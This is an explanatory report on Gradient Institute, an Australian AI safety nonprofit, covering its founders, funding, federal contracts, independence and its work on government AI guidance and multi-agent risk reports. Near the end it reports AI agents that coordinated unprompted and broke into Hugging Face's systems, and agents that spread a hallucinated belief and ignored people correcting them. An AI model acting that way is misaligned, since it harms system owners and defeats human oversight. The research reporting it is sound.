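# Gradient Institute's funding, partnerships and influence on Australian AI policy

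## What Gradient Institute is, who founded it and who works with it

Gradient Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Sydney. Its staff study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), advise governments and companies that use it, train people to use it safely, and write submissions to government on AI policy. Three organisations launched it at the end of 2018: the insurance company IAG (Insurance Australia Group), the University of Sydney, and Data61, the data and digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The founders were concerned about fairness, for instance that a recruitment system trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination. More of the institute's recent research is about AI agents, programs that plan actions and carry them out with tools, and about the risks that arise when several agents interact.

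Gradient Institute is a small organisation. Its *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* lists ten staff. CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, a profile compiled from charity register data, gives seven to nine full-time equivalent staff and 16 to 20 volunteers for each year from 2020 to 2023. According to Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report*, it ran 45 education sessions in 2025, made four submissions to government and took part in 12 advisory boards and working groups. The institute does most of its work with other organisations, according to the same report.

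Gradient Institute Ltd is a registered charity and a public company. Australian public companies need not be listed on a stock exchange, and the institute has no shareholders. Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, a page that draws on company and contract registers, dates its incorporation to 20 February 2019. The institute does not sell AI products.

### The founding

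The partners announced the institute on 13 December 2018, two months before the company existed, so some accounts date it to 2018 and others to 2019. The University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018) sets out a plan for an independent body that would do research, build open-source tools for business and government, train people in the ethical use of AI, and advocate on policy. The institute's later work on government policy was therefore part of its original purpose.

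The insurer IAG called itself the lead partner. It was already using AI to calculate premiums, according to iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*, so research on fair algorithms was directly relevant to its business. Julie Batch, then its chief customer officer, hoped IAG would be an early adopter of the institute's techniques and tools and could use them to serve its customers better. She also described the institute's independence as critical to its purpose and invited other organisations to contribute.

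Adrian Turner, the chief executive of Data61, said Australia had to settle the ethics of AI early if it wanted the gains in productivity. Turner also presented the institute as an example of how Data61 liked to work, with "porous organisational boundaries" between itself and its partners. Duncan Ivison, a deputy vice-chancellor at the University of Sydney, wanted an ethical framework that combined technical knowledge with human needs, and argued that a university strong in both the sciences and the humanities was well placed to help build one. Ivison expected the partners to criticise one another as well as collaborate.

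Both of the institute's leaders came from its founding organisations. Bill Simpson-Young, the chief executive, had been director of engineering and design at Data61, where he led a team of 100, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*. Tiberio Caetano, the chief scientist, had co-founded the analytics firm Ambiata and was its chief scientist. The insurer IAG owned Ambiata at the time, and the University of Sydney's announcement and the parallel release by CSIRO (2018) both describe the firm as a wholly owned subsidiary. The two releases share their wording and so amount to one statement, but it comes from parties who would know.

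Simpson-Young and Caetano still hold the same posts. Batch, who spoke for IAG at the launch, is now a non-executive member of the institute's board, according to Gradient Institute's *Our Team*, which lists no employer for her.

Sources differ on Data61's role. Turner called it "a founding partner" in 2018. MINT's *Gradient Institute*, an undated page by a philosophy research group at the Australian National University (ANU), describes the institute as jointly funded by IAG, the University of Sydney and Data61. Gradient Institute's home page now names only IAG and the University of Sydney as foundation members of the company. The same page lists Data61 among many organisations that trust the institute, including the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the job site Seek.

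Data61 may have been a member and left, or it may have helped to launch and fund the institute without ever becoming a member. Neither the 2018 releases nor the institute's current pages explain the difference or give a date for any change.

### The government bodies it deals with

The institute deals with the federal government mostly through the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the industry department), which leads on AI policy. The department houses the National AI Centre, which helps businesses and other organisations adopt AI and publishes guidance for them, some of it written with Gradient Institute. The centre has moved since 2023, when its host was CSIRO, according to Gradient Institute's description of a report it released with the centre.

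The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with $30 million over four years, to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Its first publication was a report it commissioned from Gradient Institute on AI agents that interact across the boundaries between organisations. Unlike Gradient Institute, the AI Safety Institute is part of government.

### Research partners

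Data61 has kept working with the institute, whatever its formal position now is. The best outside record of this is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), on a joint exercise in which several governments tested AI agents. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The main aim was to improve testing methods rather than rank models. An agent takes many steps to reach an answer, so a test that checks only the answer can miss a dangerous step. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise. For Australia's contribution, the department drew on researchers from Data61, Gradient Institute, the University of New South Wales's AI Institute and two smaller organisations, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

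This confirms that the institute took part, as one of five sources of expertise for a country that did not lead the exercise. The department does not specify what each contributed. Gradient Institute describes a more prominent role for itself. It says it took part in three such exercises in 2025 and helped develop new ways to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, with Data61, the industry department and the UK AI Security Institute as partners.

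The University of Sydney is a member of Gradient Institute, which lists its headquarters as the Sydney Knowledge Hub in the university's Merewether Building. In July 2026 the campus hosted the AI Safety Forum, which had 329 participants and 79 speakers. The industry department sponsored the forum, and its sponsorship went to Gradient Institute. The institute's team page lists two of the university's professors, Kimberlee Weatherall in law and Kalervo Gulson in arts and social sciences, among its outside associates. Some of the associates are fellows, researchers who lend the institute their expertise while keeping their jobs elsewhere.

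ANU is not a member of the institute, but its ties are about as close as a member's. The university and the institute have a research agreement, according to MINT's page, and the institute's team page lists two ANU professors, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the lawyer Will Bateman. The institute also helps train ANU students in AI safety, and a federal graduate programme pays part of the cost. In 2025 some of those students studied the early stage of a model's training, which affects what the model can learn later. Others worked on making systems of several interacting agents safe and reliable.

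The institute has a narrower connection with RMIT University in Melbourne. It is a partner in an RMIT project on how policy can keep pace with AI. The project has a grant from the Australian Research Council, the federal agency that funds university research. The institute's team page also lists Anna Zhu, an economist at RMIT.

The work with Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, is more technical. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the two organisations looked for ways to detect any abilities that a model's developers have not tested for, before those abilities show up in use. According to Gradient Institute, the UK institute reviewed the work and encouraged its publication, which was due in 2026. UK institute staff also commented on drafts of Gradient Institute's 2025 report on multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs interact while each plans and acts towards a goal.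 These accounts come from Gradient Institute and describe collaboration and review, not endorsement by the British government.

### The insurance project

A project on AI in insurance is the fullest example of the institute working with universities and a company at once. It began with a Linkage grant, which the Australian Research Council gives for research that universities carry out with outside partners. The council's official record, *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists ANU as the recipient and a term from February 2023 to February 2026. The council granted $496,042. IAG was to add $350,000 and ANU $100,000, according to MINT.

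The worry behind the project is that better prediction can undermine the purpose of insurance. Insurance pools risk, so that many people pay a little and the few who suffer a loss do not bear it alone. The more precisely an insurer can predict each customer's losses, the more closely it can match each premium to them, and the people at highest risk may be unable to afford cover. In the Australian Research Council's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of artificial intelligence*, Lazar, who led the team, warned of new forms of discrimination, "troubling privacy violations" and a threat to the social function of insurance. Automation could also let a company reject a claim that no person has judged.

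Actuaries Digital's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of AI* (2023) describes three strands of work:

- The philosophical strand asks what makes insurance special. The law makes some of it compulsory, and lets insurers demand truthful answers from customers in ways that other industries cannot.
- The sociological strand involves talking to people about how they use and value insurance. One of its questions is whether an insurer may reasonably offer a lower price to customers who accept automated decisions with no recourse to a human.
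- The technical strand concerns how to build and test models that satisfy both anti-discrimination law and an organisation's own judgements about fairness.

The council's record also promises practical products, including design workshops, new algorithms and proposals for regulation.

Four of the team's six members had ties to Gradient Institute. The institute named the philosopher Lazar, the lawyer Weatherall and the actuary Chris Dolman as its fellows, and the data scientist Caetano was its chief scientist. The other two, the sociologist Jenny Davis and the lawyer Damian Clifford, came from ANU. Dolman was also IAG's director of data algorithmic ethics. IAG, a founding member of the institute, thus funded the project and employed one of its investigators. The project studied IAG's own industry and might end in proposals for regulating it.

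This is less odd than it sounds, because linkage grants exist to bring outside organisations into research, and anyone studying how insurers use AI needs access to people who do it. An ANU professor led the project and ANU held the grant, so neither IAG nor the institute had formal control. The people involved had also given advice that could cost an insurer money. Gradient Institute's *Ethics of insurance pricing* summarises an earlier paper in which Dolman, Lazar, Caetano and Dimitri Semenovich, another institute fellow, argued that an insurer can have good reason to reject a pricing factor even when it is lawful and predicts risk. Still, a reader of any regulatory proposal from the project would want to know about the overlap.

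The institute's team page still lists Dolman, who has since moved to the telecommunications company Telstra, and Semenovich, whom it describes as analytics director at IAG.

### Working with companies

The institute has several company partners, of which IAG is the closest. Staff from IAG, its competitor Suncorp and the Commonwealth Bank reviewed drafts of the multi-agent report. In 2026 the institute took on a more commercial role, in the Buy Australian AI Partnership, a programme that helps Australian AI companies sell to large financial firms.

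Stone & Chalk, a nonprofit that supports technology founders, runs the programme, and the National AI Centre is its principal sponsor. The founding enterprise partners are Australia's four largest banks (ANZ, the Commonwealth Bank, NAB and Westpac) and the payments company Cuscal. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, launched the programme on 27 August 2026. According to Stone & Chalk's *New Australian AI Partnership to connect homegrown AI companies with financial services* (2026), the programme is meant to help small companies, which struggle to get noticed by big buyers and then to get through those buyers' approval processes. It is also meant to help the buyers, which need to know that an unfamiliar product meets their security and legal requirements.

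Companies across the country can use online activities, and a selected group takes an eight-week course with closer access to the banks. The first course runs from 5 October to 27 November 2026, according to the National AI Centre's *Buy Australian AI Partnership Program*. Taking part does not guarantee a trial or a contract.

Gradient Institute is the "delivery partner" in the Buy Australian AI Partnership, supplying expertise in responsible AI. Accounts differ slightly on whom this helps. Charlton's *Buy Australian AI Partnership to boost homegrown AI adoption* says the institute helps participating organisations assess and adopt AI products with confidence, which sounds like a service to buyers. Stone & Chalk's *Buy Australian AI Partnership* says it helps sellers improve their evidence, governance and practices. The institute's own description, in *Gradient partnering in the Buy Australian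 AI Partnership*, is closer to Stone & Chalk's. It describes the task as helping Australian companies deliver products that earn the trust of the organisations adopting them and of the people affected.

Simpson-Young said at the launch that Australians need "a thriving local AI industry" that works safely and responsibly. Wanting this is consistent with researching the dangers of AI, and a bank that buys a badly tested product may harm its customers. But the programme exists to increase sales, and through it the institute works towards that goal alongside the firms whose use of AI it also studies.

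## Where its money comes from, and what that means for its independence

Gradient Institute had an income of about $2.0 million in 2023. Roughly 12% of it came from government and less than 1% from donations. Neither the charity data nor the institute's impact report breaks down the other $1.75 million or so. IAG, which has given the institute grants since its founding, is probably one of the largest sources of that money. Federal contracts have grown a good deal since 2023, so the institute may now rely on government more than it did then.

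### Income and spending

The figures below come from two compilations of public records. CivicGraph's *Accountability Brief* (2026) takes the institute's accounts, up to 2023, from the charity register. Stoago lists the value of the federal contracts the institute won each year. The shares are approximate because CivicGraph rounds income to the nearest $100,000.

| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus | Government income | Government share | New federal contracts |
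|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.5m | $2.0m | $519,000 | $447,000 | 18% | $11,000 |
| 2021 | $2.2m | $1.9m | $333,000 | $411,000 | 19% | none |
| 2022 | $2.4m | $2.0m | $342,000 | $269,000 | 11% | $23,000 |
| 2023 | $2.0m | $2.0m | –$10,000 | $230,000 | 12% | $220,000 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | $389,000 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | – | $710,000 |
| 2026 (part) | – | – | – | – | – | $443,000 |

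Government supplied about 15% of the institute's income over the four years for which accounts are available. The institute ran a surplus in each of the first three, and its total assets rose from $727,000 to $1.6 million by 2023. CivicGraph flags the institute's 2023 deficit as something to monitor, but it was only half a percent of income.

The last column counts each contract at its full value in the year the institute won it, even if the money arrives over several years, so its figures are not a part of the government income beside them. In 2020 and 2021 government income was far larger than the federal contracts, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. Possible sources include grants and state agencies; the institute's home page lists several New South Wales bodies among the organisations that trust it.

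It is less clear whether "government income" includes payment for contracts. In 2023 government income and the federal contract were close, at $230,000 and $220,000, but that could be a coincidence. If the government figure left contracts out, adding that year's federal contract would raise the government share of the institute's income to about 22%. Either way, most of the institute's 2023 income came from outside the federal government.

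That may have changed, since the new federal contracts of 2025 were worth more than a third of the institute's 2023 income.

The likely sources of the remaining income are a grant from IAG and fees. Donations were $15,000 in 2023, according to CivicGraph, so any substantial IAG grant that year must be recorded under another heading. Gradient Institute says it advises IAG and the Commonwealth Bank, and has assisted the bank since 2021. It also runs courses, and in 2025 it produced six editions of a report on coming developments in AI for partner organisations. It does not say what any of these organisations pay.

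### Federal contracts

The institute won 21 federal contracts between 2020 and the first half of 2026, worth about $1.8 million. Stoago's headline figure is 19 contracts and $1.7 million, because its breakdown by buyer omits two contracts from April 2026 that its yearly figures include. The table adds back both contracts, a $75,000 sponsorship by the industry department and $44,000 of training for the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission.

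| Buyer | Contracts | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry department | 6 | $977,000 | 54% |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 5 | $484,000 | 27% |
| Department of Defence | 5 | $194,000 | 11% |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | 2 | $73,000 | 4% |
| Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission | 1 | $44,000 | 2% |
| Attorney-General's Department | 1 | $15,000 | 1% |
| Services Australia | 1 | $11,000 | 1% |

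The Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency), Defence and the Criminal Intelligence Commission together account for 40% of the total. They mostly bought training. Their largest training contract, for $220,000, was the only federal contract the institute won in 2023.

The industry department became a client later. Amounts and dates in the two compilations show that all six of its contracts date from 2024 or later. The contracts are mostly for writing and research. Two research contracts appear to match the reports on AI agents that the department commissioned. One, for $110,000, ran from March to June 2025, just before the department published its first agent study in July. The other, for $270,000, began in February 2026, and its title matches the subject of the follow-up study, on agents that interact across organisations.

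The contract categories don't reliably show what the department received for the rest. Three contracts worth $522,000 are categorised as "writing and translation services", but their titles are "Purchase of Information Technology Services", "Specialist Education and Training Services" and "AI Training". Judging by their amounts, all three are the department's. Some of this money may have paid for guidance documents and some for courses.

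Two entries could also mislead anyone who adds up the contracts:

- The two training contracts, each for $163,000, have the same contract number, start date and end date in CivicGraph. They may be one contract that the data count twice. Their different titles leave open the possibility that they are two parts of one job. If they are a duplicate, the total falls to about $1.6 million, the industry department's share to half, and the 2025 figure to $547,000.
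- CivicGraph lists the $270,000 agent study as both government funding and a government contract. Its headline total of $1.3 million in "funding and contracts" therefore includes the same money twice.

The original notices on AusTender, the federal tender register, are better evidence than either compilation. CivicGraph advises readers to check important claims against primary sources.

Fourteen of the 21 contracts (67%, the figure Stoago gives) came by limited tender, in which an agency approaches suppliers directly instead of calling for open bids. By value, the share is about 63%. Limited tender is an ordinary way to make small purchases, and ten of the contracts were for less than $50,000. Still, it means that much of this work depends on officials knowing the institute and thinking well of it.

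### Grants, donations and sponsorship

Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, has made Gradient Institute two grants. The institute does not state the amounts. The first paid for a programme to help not-for-profits use AI responsibly. It offered courses, webinars and individual advice, and reached 138 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, according to the institute. Some of the programme's templates later contributed to government guidance. The second pays for a public education programme about AI that began in January 2026.

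Other gifts on record are small. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended US$20,000 for the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. The industry department provided the $75,000 sponsorship for the 2026 forum, which was about three times as large as the 2024 event. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* carries a notice that the views expressed are not necessarily those of the Commonwealth.

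In November 2023 the technology studio Cadent, a social enterprise that puts more than half its profits into charities and similar projects, donated money to the institute for AI safety research. The donation was to support a PhD student for three months, according to the press release *Gradient Institute Receives Donation From Cadent For AI Safety Research* (Scoop, 2023). The student would study how people might use language models to manipulate others for commercial, political or criminal ends, and look for technical defences. The release gives no amount. If the institute's 2023 accounts cover November, the donation was at most $15,000, the total donations for the year.

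The Minderoo Foundation and the Telstra Foundation also appear on the institute's home page, in a list of organisations that trust it. The page does not identify them as donors, and the list also includes clients and research partners.

Gradient Institute wants more philanthropic money. Ahead of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Sydney in December 2026, it advertised for "collaborators and funders" for programmes including three on AI safety.

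### Three senses of independence

Gradient Institute says on its website that "we answer only to our mission, not to commercial or political interests", and gives this as the reason people trust it. In the 2025 impact report, Simpson-Young says the institute deliberately keeps its distance from lobbying and from the AI industry's competing interests.

Some facts support this. The institute has no shareholders or AI products, and CivicGraph finds no political donations on file. But every organisation that pays its staff has to find the money somewhere, and "independent" can mean several things:

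- **Control:** no outside party can choose the institute's directors, change its rules or decide what it works on.
- **Reliance:** the institute could lose any one payer without having to shrink or change direction.
- **Freedom to criticise:** the institute can publish findings that a payer dislikes, without needing that payer's permission or fearing for its funding.

An organisation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a company with no outside members may still depend on a single client, and a body with only one funder may have a firm agreement that protects what it publishes.

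### An insurer as founding member

IAG is the hardest case because it both funds the institute and is a member of the company. Members of a nonprofit company usually vote on its constitution and its directors. Neither the institute's home page nor its impact report explains what rights its two foundation members have. The other foundation member is the University of Sydney, so IAG does not have sole control. But CivicGraph lists only three directors, and Batch, who spoke for IAG at the launch, is on the board. One person can have real influence on a board that small, although directors must by law act in the interests of the company.

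The institute says that IAG has given it "significant financial grant support" since its founding, and that this support underpins its ability to do research independently. That is plausible, because a grant with few conditions lets researchers work on questions that no client would pay for. But it also means that the research depends on IAG continuing to give.

The institute does not state in its impact report how much of its income comes from IAG, so it is unclear how badly losing IAG would hurt it. The accounts in CivicGraph would look the same whether IAG supplied a tenth of the institute's 2023 income or more than half. The institute's assets of $1.6 million equal about nine or ten months of spending, but its reserves may be smaller than that, because total assets are counted before subtracting debts and money received for work it has yet to do.

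The insurance project that IAG helped pay for, and the fellows' paper on pricing, are some evidence that it accepts unwelcome conclusions. But both concern a whole industry, and a harder test would be whether the institute would publish a finding that IAG itself had treated its customers unfairly. The 2025 impact report mentions no dispute with a funder, but an impact report would be unlikely to mention one.

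### A technology company's charity as funder

Google.org's funding raises fewer concerns about control, because Google.org is not a foundation member and its grants are for particular programmes. It is hard to judge how much the institute relies on Google.org without knowing the amounts. The first grant has ended, and the institute went on to win more government work, so it does not seem to have depended on Google.org alone.

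The possible conflict of interest concerns what the institute says about AI companies. Both grants are for education rather than for assessing Google's models. But teaching responsible use of AI also encourages its use, and Google gains when more people and organisations feel confident using it. The institute also advises on rules that Google might have to follow. In 2025 its staff joined two working groups on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model that Google makes. The institute says they brought views independent of commercial and political agendas. In the same report, it thanks Google.org for funding and records a meeting with Google DeepMind.

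Taking the grants does not show that the institute softened its views, and it has publicised failures at leading AI companies. In a 2026 explainer, it described how agents in training or testing had begun to work together without being told to, and how about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This is evidence that the institute is willing to report bad news about the industry, though criticism of Google would be more direct evidence.

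### A department that is both client and target of advocacy

Although the Department of Industry, Science and Resources is not a member of the company, it has influence through commissioning work, which lets it choose the question, the budget and the deadline. Its *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) describes the first agent study as part of the department's own effort to understand emerging risks. Such a study can reach independent conclusions even though the client chose the subject.

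The institute's reliance on the department has grown. Excluding the possible duplicate, the department awarded it contracts worth $273,000 in 2025 and $345,000 in the first half of 2026. That could be well over a tenth of a year's income. If the department stopped awarding contracts, the institute would probably lose income within months, because most of these contracts last less than a year. The department also leads on AI policy, so the institute cannot easily advise the federal government on AI without dealing with the department.

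The institute sends the department submissions that criticise the department's proposals. This is evidence of its independence, since a contractor that feared for its income might keep quiet. But a formal submission is a safe way to disagree, because the government asks for them and receives many.

*Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the commissioned follow-up agent study, acknowledges the department's funding, and all five authors are from Gradient Institute. The report carries a notice that it does not commit the Commonwealth to any course of action, so the government is free to ignore the findings. Whether the institute was free to publish findings that the department disliked would depend on the contract, particularly on who owned the text and who approved its release.

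The institute's work with Defence and the intelligence agencies raises the same question, but less public information is available about it. Both could become large users of AI, and their powers can greatly affect the people they are used on. The institute trains their staff, which may do more for safety than outside criticism, but also gives it a reason to be careful about criticising them.

### How much it discloses

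The institute is open about who funds particular pieces of work. It names Google.org as the funder of its two education programmes and the department as the funder of its agent research, and it acknowledges IAG's continuing support. However, its impact report contains no accounts or funding amounts, and it does not rank the funders or give the share of income each provides.

The institute also does not name all its main payers. The Australian Signals Directorate and the Department of Defence, its second and third largest federal buyers, together supply over a third of its federal contract money, but neither appears in the 2025 impact report or among the organisations listed on the home page. The report refers only to work with "other federal and state government agencies". Security agencies may prefer that their suppliers not advertise such work.

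Grattan Institute, a public policy think tank in Melbourne, is a useful comparison. It publishes full accounts, audited by KPMG. Its *Annual Financial Report* shows income of $9.0 million for the year to June 2025, of which $5.4 million came from interest and investments, $2.7 million from donations and $0.9 million from other sources. The report also states that no director benefited from a contract between Grattan and the director's own firm. A similar statement from Gradient Institute would be helpful, since its board includes a former senior executive of its founding insurer.

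Grattan Institute also lists its supporters. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* groups individual donors and family foundations by gift size, with one band for $10,000 or more and another for $2,000 or more. It also gives totals for anonymous donors, 49 of whom gave $10,820 between them. But the top band has no upper limit, and Grattan names corporate affiliates, including the bank Westpac, without stating how much each gives.

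Grattan has more than four times the income that Gradient Institute had in 2023, and about $34 million in investments that would still produce income if a donor withdrew. Gradient Institute has to earn or raise most of its budget each year, and some clients may want their fees kept private. It could still publish the share of its income that comes from IAG, from government and from its largest other payer, which would largely show how much it relies on them without revealing the terms of any contract.

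## The government guidance and reports it has written

Gradient Institute has influenced Australian AI governance most directly by writing text that the government published. The main example is the Guidance for AI Adoption, the government's core advice to organisations on using AI responsibly, which the National AI Centre released in October 2025. The institute has also written two research reports on AI agents for the industry department. The government credits the institute for all of this work. It is harder to establish how much of the guidance was new, and whether organisations act differently because of it.

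### The Guidance for AI Adoption

Gradient Institute says the National AI Centre engaged it in July 2025. The centre published the guidance on 21 October. The guidance has two versions, both voluntary and containing the same six practices. Foundations is a short version for organisations in the early stages of using AI, such as small businesses and not-for-profits. Implementation practices is a longer version for governance professionals and technical experts.

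The table summarises the Foundations version of the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). The last column lists the guardrails on the same subjects from the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the guidance updates.

| Practice | What an organisation should do | 2024 guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | Put a senior leader in charge of AI governance, write an AI policy, and later name a person responsible for each system | 1 |
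| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Work out whom a system may affect, and give those people a way to challenge its decisions | 7, 10 |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | Screen each use of AI for risks that are unacceptable or need extra attention | 2 |
| 4. Share essential information | Keep a register of AI systems, and tell people when they are dealing with AI | 6, 8, 9 |
| 5. Test and monitor | Ask suppliers for proof of testing, test before use, and watch for changes afterwards | 3, 4 |
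| 6. Maintain human control | Have a person oversee each system, with the means to pause it or shut it down | 5 |

Foundations contains 30 actions, including 13 for getting started. Some actions apply to the whole organisation and others to each use of a system. Under the guidance, a company that uses ChatGPT both to draft marketing emails and to assess job applications should check each use separately. The checks should also match the stakes, so automated monitoring may be enough for a low-stakes system, while a person should review high-stakes decisions.

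Three templates help with the first steps: a model AI policy, a register for listing AI systems, and a short screening questionnaire for deciding how much control each use needs.

Gradient Institute developed Foundations and the templates with the National AI Centre, according to both the centre's *Acknowledgements* and the institute's own account. The longer version is mostly the work of others. The centre developed it from the 2024 standard, with involvement from Data61, the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, and Gradient Institute. More than 160 organisations took part in consultations. In a later list, *Recognising our contributors*, the centre thanks Data61 and the Human Technology Institute for the longer version, but credits Gradient Institute only with Foundations and the templates.

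It is less clear who devised the six practices. Gradient Institute says it developed them with the National AI Centre. But the centre started work on the update in late 2024, at least six months before it engaged the institute, and may already have settled part of the structure. In *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, CSIRO, Data61's parent agency, also presents the guidance as a product of its own work with the centre.

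### What changed from the 2024 standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) has ten guardrails, written mainly for organisations that use AI. The update covers the subjects of all ten in six practices, and extends the advice to AI developers. It is also plainer and shorter, with ten pages in Foundations compared with more than 60 in the standard.

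In the centre's consultations, businesses already advanced in AI found the standard useful, but most businesses asked for something non-technical staff could follow. The institute's contribution in 2025 was therefore probably more to make existing advice usable than to decide what responsible use requires. That matters to small businesses, which are unlikely to employ anyone to read a technical standard.

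The institute had helped with the existing advice too. The department thanked it as one of three partners in the "creation and development" of the 2024 standard, again with Data61 and the Human Technology Institute, and listed ten consultation partners and 11 reviewers separately. The institute described its role more modestly in *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, writing only that its team "had input". Neither account identifies the passages the institute worked on.

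The first nine of the 2024 guardrails closely matched the binding rules that the government was then proposing for high-risk AI, and the department said the standard set expectations for future legislation. Foundations gives no indication of future legislation and presents the practices as a way to earn trust and raise productivity.

### From a not-for-profit project to national templates

The templates grew out of a Google.org-funded programme for not-for-profits, in which Gradient Institute wrote open-source governance templates and helped three not-for-profits try them before a wider release. One result, the *AI Policy Template for Australian NFPs*, is dated 25 July 2025. The National AI Centre engaged the institute that same month, and the national policy template followed in October.

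Gradient Institute says in its impact report that the earlier templates "formed the foundations" of some of the national ones. In *Education & Resources*, it makes the weaker claim that the not-for-profit policy template "inspired" the national one. Neither account identifies an earlier version of the register or the screening tool, so only the national policy template can be clearly traced to an earlier one.

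Google's charity funded early work on a document that the Australian Government now offers to every business. Nothing in the six practices obviously favours Google. Buyers who follow practice 5 will ask for proof that a system has been properly tested, which makes more work for companies that sell AI. The government got templates that had already been through a small trial among organisations with little money and few technical staff.

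### Who uses the guidance

According to the institute, the guidance is the official AI advice on business.gov.au, the federal website for businesses. The institute also says that the Future Skills Organisation, a national workforce training body, has embedded the guidance in AI training, and that the public vocational colleges known as TAFE use it in their teaching. It reports more than 27,000 "interactions with AI guidance materials" in 2025.

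The first sign is weaker than it looks, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources runs business.gov.au, according to the site's *AI transparency statement*. The department also says its own use of AI aligns with the guidance. Both facts confirm that the guidance has official standing, but in both cases the department is using its own advice.

The training is better evidence because a course can reach people who would never look for a government document. But the institute sits on a technical committee for an AI project at the Future Skills Organisation, so the organisation's decision may not have been independent of the institute.

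The 27,000 interactions are hard to interpret because the institute does not say which materials it counted or whether an interaction is a download, a page view or something else. One person could account for several. An organisation could also download the guidance without appointing an accountable leader or testing a system, and it does not have to report whether it follows voluntary guidance.

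In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey that the centre cites in the guidance, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices. The survey came out two months before the guidance, so it cannot measure the guidance's effect. A later edition could show whether practice has improved, but attributing any improvement to the guidance would require comparing organisations that used it with similar ones that did not.

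The institute could gain from wider uptake of the guidance. In its announcement of the release, *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), it invited organisations that needed help with implementation to get in touch.

### The 80% claim

The most prominent figure in the institute's impact report is its claim to have shaped 80% of the Australian Government's AI guides for industry. A footnote defines this as the share of the industry department's AI guidelines for industry, from 2019 to 2025, that were "co-written or influenced by Gradient Institute". The footnote links to the department's publications but does not list the guides, so a reader cannot repeat the calculation. "Influenced" could mean anything from drafting a chapter to commenting on one.

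The acknowledgements in the department's publications allow a rough check. Two guides do not name the institute. In *The AI Impact Navigator* (2024), a guide for leaders on the effects of AI, the National AI Centre thanks Data61 and the members of a think tank, whom it does not list. In *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), the centre names Data61 as its partner.

| Publication | Year | Does the government credit Gradient Institute? |
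|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard | 2024 | Yes, as one of three partners |
| The AI Impact Navigator | 2024 | No |
| Guidance for AI Adoption: Foundations | 2025 | Yes, as co-developer |
| Guidance for AI Adoption: Implementation practices | 2025 | Yes, as one of three contributors |
| Three templates for the guidance | 2025 | Yes, as co-developer |
| Being clear about AI-generated content | 2025 | No |

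Gradient Institute is credited with contributing to two of the four guides (50%) if the Guidance for AI Adoption counts as one publication, or six of eight (75%) if the guidance's two versions and three templates count separately.

Counting two more documents would bring the figure to 80%, or eight out of ten. One is the institute's 2025 report on multi-agent systems, which is closer to research than to guidance. The other is *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, which the institute wrote and released with the National AI Centre in 2023. CSIRO hosted the centre then, so it is doubtful whether this was an industry department publication.

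The institute may have calculated this differently. The department may also have published other guides in those seven years, and the institute may have contributed to some without credit. The claim is plausible, but it depends heavily on what counts as a guide. It is also a poor measure of influence, because a document the institute largely wrote counts the same as one it only commented on.

Gradient Institute says in *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* that the federal, state and territory governments drew on the 2023 report for their joint framework on using AI. The joint framework also highlights a paper on algorithmic bias that the institute wrote with the Australian Human Rights Commission.

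### Two reports on multi-agent systems

The industry department commissioned both of the institute's reports on agents that interact. In the first, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined agents under the control of a single organisation. For example, when a company hires someone, its personnel agent might deal with an IT agent that sets up access and a finance agent that arranges pay. The authors describe six ways in which such a group can fail:

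- One agent's unreliable work spreads through the group as others build on it.
- Agents misunderstand one another, lose information or get stuck in a loop of messages.
- Agents that use similar models share the same weaknesses, so they fail together.
- Agents reinforce one another's errors when they should be checking them independently.
- An agent acts on a wrong assumption about what another agent knows or wants.
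- Each agent pursues its own goal sensibly, but the combined result is bad for the organisation.

The report covers how to identify and analyse these failures, but not how to judge their severity or treat them, because both depend on the organisation. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the system's exposure to real conditions, so that failures appear before they can do much harm.

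The Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, by Reid and colleagues in August 2026, extended the analysis to agents from different organisations. It distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, called federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet in open environments such as the internet, where no central authority governs them.

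Four types of failure can occur at each tier. The simplest is miscoordination, such as a botched handover between agents. Another is propagation, in which an error, a false belief or a malicious instruction spreads. Reid and colleagues give the example of a public experiment in which one agent hallucinated a contact list and a second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list had been corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, although people kept telling them that it had never existed.

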